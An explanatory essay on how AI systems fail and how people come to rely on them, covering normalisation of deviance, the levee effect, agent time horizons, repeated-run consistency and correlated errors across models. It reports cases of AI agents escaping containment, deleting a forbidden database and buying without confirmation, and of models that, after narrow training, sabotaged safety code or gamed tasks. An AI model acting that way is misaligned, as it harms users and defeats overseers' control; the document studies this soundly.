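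Most of these people were learning something new, so the experiments are better evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill than that it makes them lose one. An organisation may still eventually lose the skill, as Bainbridge foresaw, when its experienced workers retire. Managers may not notice in time if they judge workers by what they do with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently scored higher with AI than they could without it.

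### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Organisations can come to accept a danger even when their members examine it closely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this happened at NASA. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. People accept something that falls short of their own standards, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually start to treat it as normal.

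Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they analysed that too and widened the range they would accept. A flight in January 1985 eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

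The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but by the time of the Challenger launch, those who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe.

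Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe, so enforcing the rules more strictly might not have prevented the accident. NASA still had procedures for stopping a launch, but they had become much harder to use.

### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI development shows all four causes of drift towards unsafe practice: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. Companies are racing one another, and each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

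Barkett and colleagues' strongest evidence is probably about oversight. They note that AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of that aircraft's safety analysis on behalf of the FAA, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

The rest of the case is weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters and looked for what preceded them, so they can't say how many organisations face the same pressures without having a disaster. Research on highly reliable organisations has a similar weakness because it studied only successes. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work and admit that "consistency is not proof". They cite departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies, but these could also happen in organisations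 that are learning.

The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, so they also go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat it that way. But this evidence is usually much weaker than people assume. A new AI model also differs from the last one, so the old record only partly applies to it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest telling drift from learning by looking at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new findings about safety, but if they are drifting, policies should become more permissive after competitors make a move. Companies' responses to near-misses would also be informative, as such responses were in Sagan's study of nuclear weapons. One near-miss occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems.

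### The levee effect

In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White noticed that flood protection in the United States encouraged people to build on flood plains. A levee stops the small floods that used to remind people of the danger, so more people move in. A flood that overtops the levee then does more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a river floods a plain with 100 houses once every ten years on average, and a levee reduces this to once every hundred years. The table shows how the result depends on what people build afterwards.

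| | Houses on the plain | Houses flooded each time | Average flooded per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Levee, no new building | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Levee, some new building | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Levee, heavy new building | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

With 1,000 houses, the average damage is back to what it was before the levee, but it comes in one disaster a century instead of ten smaller floods. The levee may still have been worth building, since a thousand households have had somewhere to live.

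New Orleans is the best-known case. After a hurricane flooded parts of the city in 1965, the federal government planned better levees. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that officials expected 79 per cent of the benefits to come from new building that the levees would make possible, so they counted the levee effect as an advantage. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the defences and flooded about four fifths of the city.

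Rules can also leave people less able to recover when a system fails. American law requires many homeowners with mortgages to buy flood insurance if they live in a high-risk area, but usually not if an officially approved levee protects them. Households that go without insurance then have less money to rebuild if the levee fails.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Something similar might happen to civilisation as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that some future invention might, by default, devastate the civilisation that makes it. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that useful and mostly harmless technologies could have the same result as they accumulate. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation will become more fragile until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

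For this to happen, people must be unable to go back to simpler systems. Manheim's example is a dairy farm that once kept its records on paper. If it now depends on online software and the servers go down, the farmer may not know what feed is in stock. Failures must also be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before anything goes wrong. Finally, failures must either set off further failures or have a common cause. The condition about rare failures implies that moderate spending on safety can backfire by preventing the small failures that would have warned people.

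Manheim illustrates the danger with a simple formula. If a system needs N others, and each fails independently with probability F, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

If F is 1 per cent, a farm that needs 3 other systems has a 3 per cent chance of losing at least one of them, and a farm that needs 50 has a 39 per cent chance. But the formula assumes that nothing has a substitute. If each of the 50 systems has an equally reliable and fully independent backup, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, which makes the complicated farm safer than the simple farm without backups. If a tenth of failures disable both a system and its backup, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. The argument therefore depends less on how many technologies people use than on whether those technologies have substitutes that fail for different reasons.

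Manheim gives an example of a hidden shared dependency. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, several car manufacturers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Some manufacturers stopped taking orders for certain colours for a while, but the consequences were mild because cars could be made in other colours. A shortage of fertiliser or electricity would be far more serious.

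He also lists assumptions that would refute the hypothesis if they were false. At least one critical system must keep becoming more efficient and less resilient, growth must not make resources so abundant that robustness is cheap, and fragility must stay hard to detect. He concedes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. Deaths from natural hazards have also fallen as societies became more complex, which doesn't fit a steady rise in fragility, though a century without a global collapse is weak evidence about very rare ones. Even a small constant risk makes collapse nearly certain over an indefinite period, so the hypothesis has little practical use without an estimate of how quickly fragility grows.

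In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue more cautiously that the world has become more vulnerable to catastrophes that would kill about a tenth of humanity, because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology. They explain the effect of interconnection with a borrowed example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

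Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe "latent risk", which does no harm until conditions change. If people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly had to stop, the planet would warm very quickly. Industrial farming may carry a similar risk, because it greatly increased harvests in the twentieth century and most people now depend on it to survive. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that the three trends have brought large benefits and help the world absorb small shocks. They don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so we can't tell from their framework whether the added risk outweighs those benefits.

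### When reliance is reasonable

A system that sometimes fails can still be the best choice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly, and the doctor would have been right about 6 of the 10 patients the AI gets wrong. If the doctor can't tell which 6 those are, always following the AI means misdiagnosing them, but correctly diagnosing 16 others whom the doctor would have misdiagnosed. An experiment that tested only the AI's wrong answers would count the 6 errors as overreliance and miss the 16 corrections.

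*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI help made the diagnosis of lung tissue worse in 0.6 per cent of observations and improved it more often. Being cautious about AI advice can also lead to errors. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the dermatology participants usually stuck to a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction only about 10 per cent of the time. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct.

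A designed system should be judged against what people would do without it. Autopilots contributed to the loss of Air France 447, but flying would not be safer if tired crews steered by hand all night. Flying became about 40 times safer per boarding during the decades when aircraft came to depend more on software.

This comparison can change over time, though. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, points out that decisions to hand over a task may each be reasonable even as together they wear away the skill. A doctor who was right 80 times in 100 when the AI arrived may, after years of following it, be right only 70 times unaided. Following the AI is then an even better choice on an ordinary day, but an outage does more harm.

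Organisations can limit this loss by practising without the system, if a failure would be serious enough to justify the effort. After Air France 447 and similar accidents, regulators required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls. A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and track what they find. Countries can't rehearse the loss of fertiliser or electricity in the same way, so they have to depend more on stockpiles and on alternatives that are already in use.

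## Does advanced AI fail like a machine or like a natural system?

Engineers who build a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, write little of it themselves. They choose the network's layout, the text it trains on and the measure of success. A training program then has the network predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the real word more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can translate text and write arguments and software. The engineers can read every weight, but nobody chose any of them, and nobody can say what most of them do individually.

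Designers choose a trained network's parts and purpose, but training sets the strength of its connections. An engineer can compare a failed bridge with its drawings, but a network has no such drawings. However, engineers can copy a network exactly, restore an earlier version or run the same test on it a million times, which nobody can do with a forest.

### Networks as complex adaptive systems

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts adapt to one another and to their surroundings. Attempts to control such systems often have unintended effects. When a city builds highways to relieve congestion, the new roads attract more drivers. When a park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, the predator also eats native animals.

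Steinhardt thinks ordinary engineering methods don't fully cover complex adaptive systems like these. Engineers like to divide a machine into separate modules, but the parts of these systems tend to become entangled as they adapt to one another. Redundancy, which makes machines safer, also makes neural networks harder to understand. Networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher who disables one copy may see no change and wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

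Steinhardt would use good oversight from the start of training. If developers start with graders who are easy to fool and bring in better ones later, a model could learn small deceptions and gradually refine them, much as bacteria exposed to weak doses of an antibiotic can become resistant. Critics reply that this approach stops working once a model is much more capable than its overseers. Steinhardt also suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and not building some systems at all.

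Steinhardt discusses the objection that the parts of an economy or an ecosystem are agents with their own aims, while an artificial neuron only does arithmetic. He answers that groups of neurons might behave like agents, and that in any case the people around a model react to it. The second answer is easier to support, because users look for wordings that get past a safeguard, developers block them, and users look for new ones.

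Another difficulty is that a network resembles a complex adaptive system most clearly during training, when each weight changes in response to signals from the two neurons it connects, with no central plan for what each should do. In most products, the weights stop changing when training ends. The network is then a very large fixed formula, and any adapting happens in the notes it keeps, its users and the next round of training.

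The category is also broad. Traffic, brains, financial markets and the Earth's climate all belong to it and fail in very different ways, so we can't predict how neural networks will fail just because they belong to it too. Steinhardt's argument is a good reason to look for side effects whenever developers change a model, but we need evidence from the networks themselves to know how large those effects are.

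### What changes when a model can act

In *Viewpoint* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply and extend Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, so an accident of the kind Perrow described is only a matter of time. Like Perrow, they give no accident rate.

How tightly coupled an AI system is depends mostly on what people connect it to. When chatbots only produced text, a person had to read the answer and decide what to do with it, which gave the system some slack. An AI agent is a model that can also act, for example by editing files, running commands or spending money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest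 may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

Suppose an agent handles 200 refund requests a day and gets 20 wrong. If nobody checks its decisions, all 20 errors go through. If a clerk checks every decision and catches nine errors in ten, 2 go through. If the clerk grows complacent and catches only a third, as the volunteers did in Parasuraman's flight simulator, about 13 go through.

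Rabanser and colleagues cite two failures from 2025 in which people had tried to keep some slack. In one, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. In the other, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without the journalist's confirmation.

Replit responded by separating the database that developers experiment on from the one that customers use. This makes the system less tightly coupled but doesn't make the model more reliable. Undo functions, spending limits and delays before irreversible actions work the same way. These safeguards are incomplete because an agent pursuing a goal may work around them, which neither a broken machine nor the weather does.

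### Damage to the weights

Neural networks can withstand a lot of random damage. In 2019 Adnan Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan tested a network that recognises images and stores its weights in 93 million bits, each a 0 or a 1. Switching 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1 per cent. But when they searched for the most harmful bits, switching just 13 cut its accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

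Some language models have had an even more extreme weakness. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight to zero could stop a model with about 7 billion weights from producing sensible text, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights did comparatively little harm. They called such critical weights "super weights" and located them by looking for a sudden spike in the signals inside the network.

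*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) later found the same weakness in two versions of OLMo, a family of models with published training data and methods. In some other models, removing the largest weights had no effect. Those models may still have a critical weight, since the largest weight isn't necessarily the most important one, but we can't assume that every language model has one.

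Random tests are very unlikely to find a single critical weight in a large AI model. If there is one among 7 billion, a tester who removes a million weights at random has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including it. Critical parts are much more common in the bacterium *E. coli*, where about 7 per cent of genes proved impossible to delete.

Networks also have spare capacity. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that 30 to 50 per cent of models' layers could be removed with little loss of performance when the models were retrained to represent text for tasks such as search. This is more like surgery followed by rehabilitation than an injury, because the researchers chose which layers to remove and then trained the rest.

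For most users, damaged weights are a minor danger because engineers can check the file that holds them and replace it with a perfect copy. A model's dependence on single weights matters more when engineers compress it by rounding or removing weights, because they have to preserve the critical ones. It may also matter if an attacker can alter the computer's memory.

### When narrow training has broad effects

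Deliberate changes are harder to manage than accidental damage, because developers retrain their models all the time. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but when the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans.

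It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time to a wider set. The original model almost never did. The effect nearly disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. So the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, as well as how to write it.

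Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, including models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona", and found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

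These experiments used training data that no sensible developer would choose, but Anthropic found a related effect under more realistic conditions in November 2025. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's own training process. The model then behaved badly in other ways too. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this other bad behaviour, even though the model still cheated.

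Ordinary software has side effects too. Microsoft's update in July fixed one problem and introduced the defect that later brought down its email service. But a programmer can usually trace such a defect to particular lines of code and see from them why it happened. Betley and colleagues had to ask the model questions that had nothing to do with its training to discover the side effect. In that respect a network is more like an organism, in which changing one gene can affect several apparently unrelated traits.

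Recovery is much more like repairing a machine than treating a patient, because a developer can restore the model from a saved copy of its old weights. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and a test that covered only programming would have missed the change.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Reliability engineers would also ask how an agent's chance of success falls as its tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

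The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these measurements. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, as measured in human working time. If T is its 50 per cent horizon, then:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

An agent that has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work then has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the task length at which it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, set the formula equal to 0.99:

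t = T × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ T/69

An agent with a one-hour horizon would therefore be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. At 99.9 per cent, the limit falls to about 5 seconds, or 1/693 of the horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides it by ten.

One would expect a constant hazard rate if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. Ord found that a constant rate fitted METR's data from early 2025 about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, a constant rate predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

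People don't follow this pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give about 0.4 per cent. (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, which is the figure for 6 hours.) People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, but the data also mix people of different abilities, which would produce a similar curve.

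### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall with time, and found that the rate fell for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that the 99 per cent horizon is probably even shorter than T/69, because even a very short task is fairly risky if the risk is highest at the start.

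But the apparent decline may come from differences between tasks. An agent tends to fail early on hard tasks, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy. The average hazard rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant, just as the average risk fell among the 1,000 natural systems in the survivorship example.

Tasks vary widely in how difficult they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and tried each task six times, it would succeed every time on only about 1 task in 64.

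Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't settle the matter. If the curve suggests a falling hazard rate, the true rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. Suppose the hazard rate within a task is proportional to t^(k−1), so that k is 1 if the rate is constant and more than 1 if it rises. Two successes in a row on a task are then as likely as one success on a task with twice the total hazard, so:

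chance that two attempts at length t both succeed = chance that one succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t

The horizon for four successes in a row is shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), so it would be a quarter as long if the hazard rate were constant (k = 1). Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which implies a k of about 1.6. On this reading, agents are more likely to fail as they get further into a task, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view.

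The weak point of that conclusion is its assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with two openly available models and a generated task in which a program could check every step. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the instructions. If the same is true of METR's tasks, long tasks may be harder from the start, and the hazard rate need not rise during the task.

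The difference matters to anyone trying to make an agent more reliable. If a task has eight parts and the agent gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 43 per cent of the time. Suppose a perfect check after each part lets the agent retry once if it failed. The completion rate rises to 92 per cent if failures are independent, but only to 65 per cent if half of them would recur on any retry. Retries are a form of redundancy, and they don't help with a task the agent always gets wrong, just as a second generator doesn't help if both are in a flooded basement.

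### How short is the 99 per cent horizon now?

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Any estimate therefore depends on the choice of curve. METR puts GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. The table compares Ord's original curve with two others that pass through both points. METR uses the log-logistic curve.

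| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 8 minutes | 14 seconds |

The last two curves agree closely at 90 per cent but differ by a factor of two at 99 per cent. Fits to the full data can differ much more. Ord reports a case in which the Weibull estimate of the 99 per cent horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic one, and the data could not show which was right.

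Models have improved a lot since GPT-5. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, Ord's rule gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 35 minutes. The other two curves give about 9 and 4 minutes if they keep the shape they had for GPT-5.

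Even these short horizons would lengthen quickly if the trend continued. A 69-fold increase takes about six doublings, so under Ord's original model an agent would be 99 per cent reliable on week-long tasks in a little under two years. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, it would take about three and a half years.

The rate of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about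 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

When extrapolated to short tasks, the smooth curves in the table may also be too optimistic for some models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Shortening a half-hour task to a few minutes may therefore barely improve reliability.

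METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a program can check most of the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. Faisal puts the companies' figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. If the hazard rate is constant, an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes implies a 99 per cent horizon of about 43 seconds.

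The true gap could be smaller, because Naam's ratios depend on a projection from a general index of AI capability and the companies' employees may give models vaguer tasks than METR does. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should therefore measure its success on their own work.

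### Reliability in repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly by having 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt the same tasks five times. There were 165 tasks that involved browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the models' tools fail.

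They scored consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its score for that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Two agents can both be right 50 per cent of the time but score differently. One that always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves each task on half its attempts scores 0.

Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and hardly any on more open-ended ones. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The models' confidence matched their success rates better than before, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

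This conflicts less with the rapid progress METR reports than it seems to. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to exclude gains in accuracy, but an agent whose success rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent is more dependable in the everyday sense, whatever happens to its consistency score. Their study also used only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

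The models' weaknesses are unlike those of most machines. Nearly all the models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A conventional booking program might crash if a database column were renamed, but the wording of a customer's refund request wouldn't affect it.

Conventional programs also usually give the same result for the same input. The agents' results varied even when the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness, where the models allowed this, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word, which can then change everything after it. An organisation can use this variation by running an agent several times and sending the case to a person if the answers disagree. But this won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time, and an agent that fails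 a task in all five runs gets a perfect consistency score for that task.

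## What happens when many organisations depend on the same AI models?

If an organisation's AI agent keeps making the same mistake, a second model could check its work, but this helps only if the second model doesn't make that mistake too. Similarly, if one bank's model misjudges a borrower, another bank's model may judge her correctly, unless both banks use the same model.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when everyone uses the same algorithm to make the same kind of decision. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. A flaw in a shared model can cause failures in many organisations at once, much as one batch of bad fuel can stop two generators.

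### A better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate.

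Suppose two firms, one after the other, each hire one of three applicants, and one applicant is outstanding. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60 per cent of the time, and an algorithm's ranking does so 70 per cent of the time. When a ranking doesn't put her first, she is equally likely to come second or third, and the other two are in random order. If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job 85 per cent of the time, because she misses out only when it ranks her last. If both use their own rankings, the second firm often hires her when the first doesn't, and she gets a job 88 per cent of the time.

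Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. Switching to it raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 44 to 50.5 per cent if its rival ranks applicants itself, and from 40.5 to 42.5 per cent if its rival already uses the algorithm. So both firms switch, and each ends up with a 42.5 per cent chance instead of the 44 per cent it would have if neither had switched.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but not that it is common. In the example, the loss is small and disappears if the algorithm ranks the best applicant first more than 76 per cent of the time.

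### Three models and a vote

Independent judgements are also what makes voting useful. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and an organisation takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the models always err together, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so it is no more accurate than one model.

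Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if the errors had been independent. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into a number of independent votes:

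n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similar correlations, 0.38 and 0.46, among 15 models on questions with definite answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a lower average of 0.25 when open-weight models judged whether false claims were true.

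The table applies these correlations to the three models in the example. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three fail together, so the table also assumes that questions vary smoothly in difficulty (following a beta distribution).

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 2.8% | 0.1% |
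| 0.25 | Judging false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.39 | Comparing sentences (Kohli) | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.46 | Mixed questions (Chen) | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | Models always err together | 10% | 10% |

At the measured correlations, voting removes between about a seventh and a third of the errors, compared with nearly three quarters if the models were independent. Other patterns of failure are possible, so with a correlation of 0.39, the majority could be wrong anywhere from 4.5 to 13.5 per cent of the time. The rate is highest if errors come only in pairs, because the two wrong models then always outvote the one that is right.

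A vote also can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. The 5.2 per cent comes from only 17 problems, so the true share could be between about 3 and 8 per cent.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer hardly improved accuracy. Combining models from different families worked better. The correlation between their errors was about 0.6, measured on a different scale from the one in the table. For models that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, this corresponds to roughly 0.32 on the table's scale. Under Li and Hai's formula, the majority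 answer from an unlimited number of models with that error rate and correlation would still be wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

### Does it help to buy from different companies?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. These results are not in the table above because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people might also choose the same one more often than chance would predict.

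Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch with a second model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tried every possible trio of models on three tests, and the majority vote beat the trio's best member in only 10, 5 and 0.6 per cent of cases. Voting may still be useful to an organisation that doesn't know in advance which model will be best.

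A checker also has to be accurate. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple programs to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treated a claim as true. With one kind of program, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of program it rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent among individual pairs, so testing particular pairs makes more sense than choosing them by family.

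Their paper also gives a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both confidently say that 61 is larger and not smaller, their answers are consistent and the test does not detect the error.

### How much harm does monoculture do?

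One common worry is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it dislikes will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. When one firm hires its top choice, the next firm can hire the runner-up, so about as many people find work as before, though they may be different people. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

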